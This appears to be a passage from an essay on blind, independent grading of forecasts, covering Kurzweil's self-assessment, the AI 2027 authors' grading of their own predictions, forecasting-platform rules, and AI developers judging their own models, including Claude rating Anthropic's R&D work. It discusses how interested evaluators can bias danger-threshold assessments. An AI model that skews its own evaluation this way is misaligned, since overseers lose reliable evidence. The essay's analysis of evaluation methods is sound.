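Borderline cases alone can't explain the difference between Kurzweil's count and the volunteers'. Counting every "cannot decide" as "true" would raise the nine volunteers' figure to only 54%.

But the graders counted different things. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions, while Armstrong counted 172 statements. For example, the book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional roads true. A grader who splits the sentence this way counts one success out of two, while one who doesn't counts a single failure. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three predictions all depend on a fourth that fails, he may count one failure where the volunteers count four.

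Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers also followed different rules. Armstrong told the volunteers not to reward ambiguity, while Kurzweil had no such instruction. To isolate the effect of Kurzweil's stake, neutral graders would have to score his list of 108 predictions using his rules for interpreting them.

The volunteers knew they were grading Kurzweil's predictions, because the instructions named him. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that people on Less Wrong would naturally be less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself. They also suggested that some volunteers might not have known about existing technology, while Kurzweil might have thought new products were more widespread than they were.

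The gap of 44 percentage points or more therefore can't be used to measure bias. It is still good evidence that his own count is a poor guide to his accuracy, because no outside grader's count came close to his. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for predictions that were often quite specific and looked a decade ahead. But his self-assessment worried them, because a forecaster can't learn from misses that he counts as hits.

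### Disagreement among outside graders

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* reports that 34 volunteers graded 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers graded all 105. Kurzweil did worse this time. About half of the 3,078 verdicts were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false", while 24% were "true" or "weakly true".

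Having so many volunteers grade each statement makes their disagreement easier to see. On an average statement, their grades were spread about as widely as if half had said "weakly true" and half "weakly false". They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays in front of the eyes.

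The graders disagreed most about the claim that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Two graders could agree on how many students lack a computer and still disagree about what counts as "rarely" or "an issue". More than 46% couldn't decide whether it was now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions. One commenter said that scientists had known this for at least a century, so it was unclear what Kurzweil was predicting.

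When graders disagree this much, the aggregation rule has a large effect. Luu objects that adding up everyone's verdicts doesn't show what share of the predictions came true. Instead, he averaged each prediction's scores, which ran from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and rounded the result. Only 3 of the 105 predictions then counted as true, although 12% of the verdicts had been "true".

Luu is right that a share of verdicts is not a share of predictions. But his method of averaging the verdicts pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, which a majority vote would have avoided. If six graders say "true" and four say "false", the average is 2.6, which rounds to "cannot decide", a verdict that none of them gave. The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, where half of the verdicts were "false" but only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) averaged out as false.

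### Eight experts on forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright used experts instead of volunteers to grade the list in 2002. He had eight people from a range of scientific fields grade it independently.

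They chose from five grades: "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" "Bingo" meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and "Okay" meant a good one that had come true. Albright numbered the grades from 1 to 5 in that order and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

The rule was fairly demanding. If six experts said "Okay" and two said "Not Yet", the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail, even though three quarters of the panel thought it had come true. Every "Not Yet" needed a "Bingo" to offset it, so a correct but unremarkable forecast could fail with little dissent.

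Despite their expertise, the graders differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They tended to agree on clearly worded forecasts, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, and to disagree on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". An organizer who wants consistent grades may therefore gain more from rewriting the questions than from hiring better judges, but no one can reword the forecasts in a book that is already published.

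Before the outcomes were known, Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Kurzweil's 94% is similar, but he gave it afterward. The gap between Kahn and Wiener's figure and the panel's 45% is therefore a sign of overconfidence, not of biased grading.

### The authors of AI 2027 grade their first year

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent, all within 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had earlier been one of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019.

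Kokotajlo was already known for a 2021 blog post about what AI would be like by 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario with Kokotajlo and others, said of that post that Kokotajlo "got it all right". He immediately added that this wasn't literally true and listed several misses, such as American chip export controls, which the post predicted for mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Alexander had a stake in the verdict because he was introducing their joint project, but by naming the misses he let readers check it themselves.

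On February 12, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a grading of its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means that reality kept pace and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% for the quantitative predictions and said that most of the others were on pace.

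For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They averaged by category instead, which gave 58% to 66%, because they thought computing power was less informative than what the systems could do. That reason is sensible, and they are more credible for choosing the less flattering figure and publishing the other. They would have been more credible still if they had announced the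 rule in April 2025, before anyone knew whether it would raise or lower the result.

They faced a similar choice over time horizons, which measure the length of task AI systems can complete by how long it takes a person. Like Kurzweil, they could grade what they had meant or what readers had seen, and they reported both. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central version of their 2025 forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

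One of the quantities the AI Futures Project graded was its own estimate of "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, a study found that the AI tools of early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down, and the project decided that its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high. This revision made progress look further behind the scenario. An outsider might have used a different estimate and reached a quite different score.

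The forecasters' best safeguard was probably publishing their calculations. They put every numerical prediction and its resolution in a public spreadsheet, and they quoted the scenario's text beside their verdicts on the other predictions. But they did the grading themselves, without blinding. The scenario had AI systems taking instructions through the office chat services Slack and Teams. The forecasters found no especially large use of either, but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was correct.

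Their stake could also have biased them in either direction. A score near 100% would have made them look like good forecasters. But during 2025 they had already pushed their forecasts to later dates, so a score well below 100% supported what they now believed.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He says they also included specific details they knew might be unlikely, because concrete stories are useful to think through. This gives the grader more discretion, since a detail that doesn't come true may be a bad forecast or just an illustration.

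Readers of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* did some outside grading in the comments. The scenario said that companies would "frequently" update their models, and Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed to the faster pace of releases. One reader gave the prediction a B or B-minus because he had expected models to retrain on each day's or week's news. Another argued that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned", meaning it reliably does what its makers intend, until something goes seriously wrong.

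An outside check is easier when the question is about a published number. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention a survey whose respondents predicted a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a separate research institute, also discusses forecasters who overshot. It found that forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. These results suggest that *AI 2027*'s authors weren't alone in expecting too much progress on benchmarks, though the results aren't a grade of *AI 2027* itself.

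### A bet on image generation

In June 2022, Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would soon be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. The test, which he describes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), used five prompts, such as one for a stained glass image of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that is holding a key. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, an AI system got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures for at least three of the prompts. He and Vitor would grade the pictures themselves, and the writer Gwern would decide if they disagreed.

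These were good terms, with a deadline, a threshold and a judge named in advance. But after only three months, Alexander looked at pictures from Google's Imagen and declared that he had won.

| Pictures | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | 3 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Surge's graders | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge's graders | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | 3 |
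| ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 | Alexander, then Gwern | 5 |

Commenters objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran a company called Surge, had his professional data labelers judge the same pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Alexander had found exactly the three successes he needed, so a single stricter reading would have lost him the bet. Surge may also have been unusually harsh. People on prediction markets had put a 62% chance on Alexander winning by the end of 2023, and some were furious at the result when Surge's graders looked again in January 2024. Many of them presumably had bets on it. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, by an outside reader, also calls Chen "a very strict grader".

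In December 2024, Alexander again counted three successes, this time for Imagen 3. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no answer and let the bet continue. By June 2025, he judged that ChatGPT 4o had passed all five prompts, and Gwern agreed that he had won.

Gwern's ruling wasn't fully independent, because he knew Alexander's verdict when he gave his own. He also had to be a little generous, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. But Alexander had five successes and needed only three, so he would still have won without the basketball.

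In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet on its terms. He objects to the broader claim that AI has mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. Alexander himself reports that ChatGPT 4o failed a harder prompt, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. Gwern could judge whether the pictures matched the five prompts, but Alexander and Vitor had never agreed on a test for the broader claim.

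## How to grade a set of forecasts blind and independently

Alexander's bet was easy to settle because the two sides had fixed the prompts, the deadline and the judge in advance. The company that wants to advertise its last twenty forecasts has a harder job because it has many questions, several judges and a reason to want high grades. The steps below put the earlier remedies in order. Experiments and field trials support the steps individually, but not the sequence as a whole.

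| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the resolution criteria and sources before anyone knows the outcome | Someone picks the reading or the source that gives the answer they want |
| 2. List each judge's stakes, and have interested judges withdraw | Several judges err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error |
| 3. Have someone else prepare a packet on each forecast that leaves out the author, the probability and who benefits | Judges favor a colleague, or work out which ruling improves the score |
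| 4. Give each judge the packets in a different random order | All the judges reach the same forecasts when they are tired |
| 5. Collect written scores before any discussion | The first person to speak moves everyone else's score |
| 6. Plant duplicates and items with known answers | Nobody notices a careless judge |
| 7. Send split decisions to a further blinded judge | One vote settles the hardest cases |
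| 8. Publish every judge's scores | Readers can't tell whether the interested judges decided the result |

The company shouldn't run the grading itself, since whoever runs it chooses the judges and the evidence. The university that picked the two outsiders could run it for a fixed fee.

### Writing the criteria

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a question from a US government tournament about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. The question's criteria specify the database, the columns to read and the hours each week when someone will check for the figure, so a judge has almost nothing left to decide.

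A named source can still lack the data needed to resolve a question. This happened with all three questions that the human expert annulled for Bosse and colleagues. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection in one case, and in the other two the permitted sources didn't publish the figure. The criteria should therefore name a backup source and specify whether later revisions count. Forecasting sites have different defaults. Metaculus replaces a defunct source with an equivalent unless the question's terms rule this out, while GJ Open normally uses the first figure released and ignores revisions.

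*Systematizing Epistemics* favors following the question's intent when the wording is ambiguous, but not when the wording is clear. A commenter objected that wording can be clear to one forecaster and unclear to another. Graders can use intent only if the forecaster wrote it down at the time. The employee who wrote "three new cities" could have added that she meant shops where anyone can walk in and buy something.

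It is too late to do this for the company's existing forecasts. The next best option is for someone who hasn't looked up the outcomes to write criteria from the original wording. She might not think of a shop that admits only invited customers, and the judges would then have to interpret "open" themselves. But nobody would have chosen the definition to fit the result.

### Choosing the judges and preparing the packets

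The university should write its recusal rule before it knows who will apply, so nobody can tailor the rule to a favorite. It should then ask each candidate about shares, bets, jobs, family ties and hopes of future work. The employee, her colleague and the investor have to withdraw. An outsider who owns shares in the competitor has a stake in one forecast, so she can skip that one and grade the rest. That leaves two judges, and the university recruits three more.

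It also mixes in twenty forecasts from rival firms. One person removes the names and probabilities and puts all the forecasts into the same format. A second person, who sees only this stripped version, gathers the evidence.

The evidence has to include what the researcher looked for and didn't find. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list in late 2025. Their three Gemini agents got the answer wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened. On another question, about government road safety grants, a Gemini agent checked the current web page, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes retrieved archived copies from the right dates. A packet should therefore contain dated copies of its sources and a list of the searches.

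Sometimes the simplest way to hide who benefits is to keep the bet secret. In *Open Thread 446*, a blogger who had defended a natural origin for COVID-19 explains that he bet on the subject and withheld the details for about two years to avoid biasing the resolution.

### Collecting the scores

Each judge marks every forecast "came true", "didn't come true" or "can't be settled", adds a sentence explaining why, and sends the form to the university. If the judges then discuss the forecasts, the university keeps both the first and the final scores.

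Suppose the university adds four duplicates and six forecasts with known answers to the forty real ones, for a total of fifty. A judge who gives a duplicate a different grade the second time is a warning that her other grades may be unreliable too. (The duplicates need slightly different wording, and should come far apart in the pile.)

The known answers should be half yes and half no. About 71% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved no, so a judge who marked everything "no" without reading it would look fairly accurate on a typical sample. These items catch carelessness better than bias, because their answers have to be clear and a judge with a stake can still grade clear cases honestly.

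In Bosse and colleagues' study, the tiebreaker for split decisions overruled the majority in 26% of the cases that had a majority. The university could likewise have a sixth judge decide every forecast on which fewer than four of the five judges agreed. She shouldn't see the earlier votes, and the university should mix in some unanimous cases so that she doesn't know which are disputed. Including unanimous cases could also reveal mistakes that all five judges made.

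Graders can also drop disputed questions. On Manifold, a prediction market site, the person who creates a market usually resolves it. If the creator is inactive and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation, or the market resolves "N/A". But dropping a miss helps a forecaster almost as much as counting it as a hit, so a single judge could help the company by refusing to agree.

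### Measuring agreement

Suppose that the company had skipped all of this and let its original five judges vote, with these results:

| Number of forecasts | Employee | Colleague | Investor | First outsider | Second outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No |

The employee and the second outsider agree on 16 of the 20 forecasts, or 80%. That sounds high, but two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

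κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The employee said yes to 90% of the forecasts and the second outsider to 70%. If their votes were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time and both say no 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time, so pₑ is 0.66. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or 0.41. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

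Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Five judges form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, six when it is four to one, and four when it is three to two. Over the twenty forecasts, the average share of agreeing pairs is 0.89. Since 83% of all votes were yes, chance agreement is 0.83² + 0.17², or about 0.72, and kappa is 0.61.

But a high kappa doesn't show that judges agree because they are right. The employee, the colleague and the investor gave identical votes, so the kappa for any two of them is 1, compared with 0.88 for the two outsiders. An organizer who kept the judges who agreed with each other most would keep the three with a stake in the outcome.

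Judges who share instructions or habits can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Two of Bosse and colleagues' three agents had the same prompt, and they disagreed on 70 of the 1,499 questions. Each disagreed with the third agent, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102 questions. The agreement between the first two therefore came partly from their shared instructions. Low kappa is still a warning that the criteria are vague or the judges careless.

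### Testing whether the blinding worked

After the judges hand in their scores, the university can ask them to guess what it hid. For each forecast, a judge guesses whether it came from the company or a rival, and whether the probability was above or below 50%. She also says how sure she is and why.

Half of the 40 real forecasts are the company's, so a judge who guesses the source at random should get about 20 right, and would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. If one judge does that well, the university can check whether she was more generous than the other judges to the forecasts she identified, and recompute the result without those grades.

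A judge who thinks highly of the company may guess that the successful forecasts were the company's, and if it really is better than its rivals, she will be right more often than chance even when the packet gave nothing away. Her reasons help show whether the blinding failed, as it did if she says "I remember this from their newsletter" rather than "it sounded like a good forecast." The questions have to wait until the scores are in, because asking earlier would encourage the judges to look for clues.

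### Leaving out the interested judges

The most direct check on a panel that included interested judges is to recompute the consensus without them. In the company's vote, a majority of the five judges found that 18 of the 20 forecasts came true. The two outsiders agreed that 14 came true and split on one more, so their count is 14 or 15. If every forecast had given a probability of 80%, the average Brier score would be 0.10 with all five judges and 0.22 or 0.19 with the outsiders alone. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so most of the company's apparent skill depends on its own people's votes.

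The outsiders could be wrong, since the employee and her colleague know the industry better, so the check shows only that the result depends on the interested judges. It also requires the scores the judges gave before any discussion.

The difference could also be due to luck, which a permutation test can check. If having a stake made no difference, the label "interested" could just as well belong to any three of the five judges. So the test goes through every way of assigning the three labels and counts how often the gap between the two groups is at least as large as the real one.

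There are only ten ways to choose three judges from five. The real labels give the largest gap of the ten, an average of 18 yes votes against 14.5, but the p-value is still 1/10, or 0.1. No pattern of votes on such a panel can reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The same is true of a panel with two interested judges out of five, because there are also ten ways to choose two.

Adding judges would lower the smallest p-value the test can produce, but grading more forecasts wouldn't, because the test shuffles judges and there would still be five of them. If the three interested judges had sat with five outsiders, there would be 56 ways to choose three judges from eight, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/56, or about 0.018. A panel of seven with two interested judges can just get below 0.05, since there are 21 ways to choose two judges from seven. On a smaller panel, 0.1 may be the lowest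 possible p-value, so that result shouldn't reassure anyone that the judges were unbiased.

An organizer who wants a more sensitive test can randomize what a judge sees. In a practice round, the university could show the investor the author and probability on a random ten of twenty forecasts and hide them on the rest. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, so even one judge could provide strong evidence that the information changes her grades. However, the university can't use the ten unblinded grades in a blinded score.

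### How forecasting platforms resolve questions

The large platforms rely mainly on written criteria and on keeping competitors away from the final decision. Their published rules don't require whoever resolves a question to be blind to the forecasts.

| Platform | Who resolves | Whether resolvers may compete | After a disputed ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Its administrators, or a named Resolution Council | Employees can't enter competitions | It may change the ruling, but prizes usually stand |
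| GJ Open | Good Judgment's question team, sometimes with outside experts | No rule in its FAQ | Good Judgment has the final say |
| Long Bets | The two bettors if they agree, otherwise the Long Now Foundation | The bettors are the first judges | No appeal in its rules |
| ACE | An independent evaluator scored the forecasts | The evaluator was separate from the teams | Not covered in the government's case study |

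Even moderators can't resolve public questions on Metaculus. The site's *Community Guidelines* describe them as elected volunteers who mediate arguments about resolutions. Metaculus (2025) bars its employees, its partners' employees, and their immediate families and households from its competitions. The *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) apply the same ban to employees of Bridgewater, an investment firm that might recruit the best forecasters. The general ban doesn't mention members of Resolution Councils, and a careful organizer would add them. People can resolve their own private questions on Metaculus, but they earn no points for them.

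A Metaculus forecaster who thinks a question is unclear can notify the administrators. If she waits until the question has closed, she needs stronger evidence. This seems sensible, because someone who complains early doesn't yet know which reading of the question will help her. Metaculus can correct a mistaken resolution later, but it generally won't award new prizes or change announced rankings.

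GJ Open users can request a resolution with a button and ask for clarifications by email. Before clarifying a question, GJ Open may consult its sponsor, who may care about the answer. As on Metaculus, the organization that made a ruling also decides whether to change it.

Long Bets, a site for public wagers that run for at least two years, first lets the bettors, who have the largest stake, decide the result. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a bet is settled if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. Their opposed interests help guard against bias, because neither can win this way without the other's consent. The winnings go to charity, and the foundation keeps half the growth of the invested stakes whoever wins. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk says he usually settles bets by email with people he trusts, and thinks Long Bets makes the most sense when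 trust is very low.

Every Long Bet must end in a win for one side, which is awkward when nobody can establish the facts. The astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Rees has a strong claim to have won if COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The bet was still unsettled when UnHerd wrote about it after the deadline. On Metaculus, such a question could resolve as "Ambiguous".

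ACE, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, was a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It separated choosing questions, forecasting and scoring more thoroughly than the public sites do. The intelligence community chose the questions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the government's case study, reports that five competing teams sent their forecasts every day to an independent evaluator for scoring. A team therefore couldn't favor itself by picking easy questions or grading its own answers.

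### Time, expertise and recognizable forecasts

Resolving one of Bosse and colleagues' questions by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with help from AI, and the slowest took 55. At 13 minutes each, fifty items would take one judge about 11 hours, and five judges about 54 hours between them. Good packets should reduce the judges' time, but someone has to prepare them. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

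Judging a single difficult question can cost far more. *Practically-A-Book Review* describes a debate about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, with $100,000 at stake on each side. The two judges each received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work. Both contestants paid them, which gave the judges less reason to please one side than if only one had paid.

Recusal also removes people who know the subject. The company's colleague may know that the competitor opened its third shop under a different name, which an outsider could miss. He can send that fact to the person preparing the packets, who can check it and include it without naming the source. It is harder to replace his judgment about whether opening by invitation is normal in the trade. The university could look for a retired manager from another firm, though she may have old loyalties.

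Judges can recognize some forecasts from their content. A prediction about the competitor's expansion probably came from someone in the same business, and disguising the competitor's name in the packet would make the evidence impossible to check. It helps to choose rival firms' forecasts on similar subjects and judges from outside the trade, though such judges know less about it. If the company has already advertised a forecast widely, removing the company's name from the packet will achieve little, and the university has to rely on judges who gain nothing from either answer.

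## AI developers' staff and models as judges of their own systems

An AI developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as the forecasting company. Its employees know the system best, and most of them stand to gain or lose from the score. Many hold shares whose value depends on what investors think the company's models can do. A good result attracts customers, and a bad one can delay a launch that a judge's colleagues have spent months on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to go public in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

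The forecasting company only wanted high grades, but an AI developer sometimes wants low ones, because it also tests whether its models are dangerous. A model that crosses a danger threshold may need stronger safeguards before release, so an employee who wants to launch on time has a reason to be generous when grading a math contest and strict when deciding whether the model could do a researcher's job. But an employee who took the job because he worries about AI may be quick to see danger, and a company that argues for regulation may find an alarming score useful.

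### Two gradings of the 2025 Math Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high school students six problems worth 7 points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, with full marks on five and nothing on the sixth, but the two companies had used different judges.

OpenAI organized its own grading panel. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently, and that the scores became final after "unanimous consensus". *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that the grading was blind. *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* notes that OpenAI did not indicate how it had paid the graders or what its arrangement with them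 was.

Coordinators of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria they used for students (Google DeepMind, 2025). They had no obvious stake in DeepMind's score, and the company hadn't picked them to do the grading.

Scientific American reports that 35 was the lowest score that earned a gold medal, so OpenAI's model would have dropped to silver if it had lost one point on any of its five proofs. Graders have to decide whether to deduct a point for a small gap in an argument, and the IMO has guidelines for that. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's graders hadn't used them, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. Luong worked for a rival, so he had a stake too, but his point about the guidelines is fair.

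Blinding probably did little here, because former medalists recruited by an AI company to grade proofs can guess where the proofs came from unless the company mixes in students' work. Requiring a unanimous score is a more useful safeguard, because one strict grader can block a score that two lenient ones would give. If each grader independently has an 80% chance of noticing a gap, the chance that it gets past all three is 0.8%. That chance is higher if the graders think alike or if the strict grader gives way in discussion.

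The strongest support for OpenAI's claim is that it published the proofs. *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, Nash and colleagues, 2025), a discussion among mathematicians, included a link to them within an hour of the first message. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can regrade a proof, unlike most work that developers judge in-house. But a finished proof doesn't show how many failed attempts the company discarded, and neither does the official grading.

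Independent grading also took longer. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a post quoted by Willison that the IMO board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that OpenAI announced its score on a Saturday, just hours after the students' results. DeepMind announced on the Monday, so a developer can get publicity sooner by grading its own work.

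### Asking staff whether a model could replace a researcher

Before it releases a model, Anthropic has to settle the vaguer question of whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, AI research might speed up a great deal. Anthropic used to answer mainly with test tasks, but its models score near the top on most of them, so it now relies on asking its staff.

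The results appear in system cards, the reports a developer publishes about its models. Anthropic included an internal survey in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The later surveys asked slightly different questions.

| Model | Staff asked | Question, in short | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | Can it completely automate a junior researcher's work? | 0 |
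| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Can it fully automate an entry-level job? | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools? | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Can it already replace an entry-level researcher? | 1 |

The respondents weren't blinded, since they were judging a model they had been using and that their employer was about to release. They also weren't a random sample. For its Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic mostly chose heavy users of Claude, who know its abilities well but may also be its most enthusiastic supporters.

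Even a random sample of 16 couldn't rule out much. If 17% of researchers at Anthropic would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The share of people who say yes also isn't the probability that yes is right, since colleagues may share a mistaken idea of what an entry-level researcher does.

The aggregation rule also favors a reassuring answer. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's threshold depended on what a majority of respondents thought, so 8 of 18 could say that the model can replace a junior colleague and the official finding would still be that it can't. A majority vote suits a contest, where errors in either direction are about equally bad. For a danger threshold, it might be better to start a proper investigation if two or three respondents say yes.

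### Following up on only some of the answers

Todd treats the Mythos Preview survey as one of several signs to weigh in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One of the 18 respondents said that the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. According to the system card, four others gave it an even chance of becoming one with three months' work on its tools. Anthropic held no follow-up conversation to clarify the question, but suspected that one would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model.

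Clarifying a question with respondents is sensible because people misread surveys, but clarifying it with only one side can bias the result. Suppose that three of 16 respondents say yes and 13 say no, and that two people on each side misunderstood the question. If the company goes back only to those who said yes, the number of yeses falls from three to one. If it goes back to everyone, the two mistaken noes also become yeses, and the number stays at three.

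The person asking can also influence the answer. If the team responsible for the release tells a junior employee that his answer was surprising, he learns which answer the team would prefer. An organizer could avoid both problems by re-interviewing everyone, or a random half of each side, with an interviewer who hasn't seen the original answers.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on those 16 people's answers. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) said that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed the survey. METR also thought that AI could speed up research substantially well before it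 replaced anyone, in which case asking whether it could replace a junior researcher is the wrong question.

Not every release gets a new case of this kind. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not exceed the company's most capable one. Later decisions rely on the earlier judgment, which makes that judgment more important.

### How much faster staff think they work

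In the same surveys, staff estimate how much more productive the model makes them. In the survey behind Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one person gave the top figure, the mean without that answer would be about 115%. For Mythos Preview, staff estimated their output at around four times what it would be without AI.

The same group said that the model more than doubled their output and that it couldn't replace a beginner. Both answers are convenient for the company, because the first impresses customers and the second keeps the model under the threshold. Both may also be true, since a tool can make workers much faster without being able to do their job.

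A 2025 experiment gives good reason to doubt the productivity figures, though. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimated and actual speed still matters.

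METR (2026) has since surveyed AI users about how much AI increases the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that they had the earlier experiment in mind. They also have some reason to give low figures, since METR became well known for finding a slowdown. Either way, groups using similar tools can report quite different gains, which suggests that the answers depend partly on what people expect.

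Todd's favorite measure is revenue, which avoids the problem because it uses no judges. Customers have to pay, and a company can't easily fake that. But revenue, like the rates that replaced LIBOR, measures something slightly different from what people wanted to know.

### An index that Claude helps to score

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which came from Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

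Anthropic's own models rated its AI R&D work, using evidence the company assembled from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

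The judge, the worker and the company that publishes the score are therefore all connected. The 26% figure could still be right, but these connections make the line between AL3 and AL4 important, because most of the work is close to it. If exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the rating model wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, a reported 26% would mean a true figure of about 19%.

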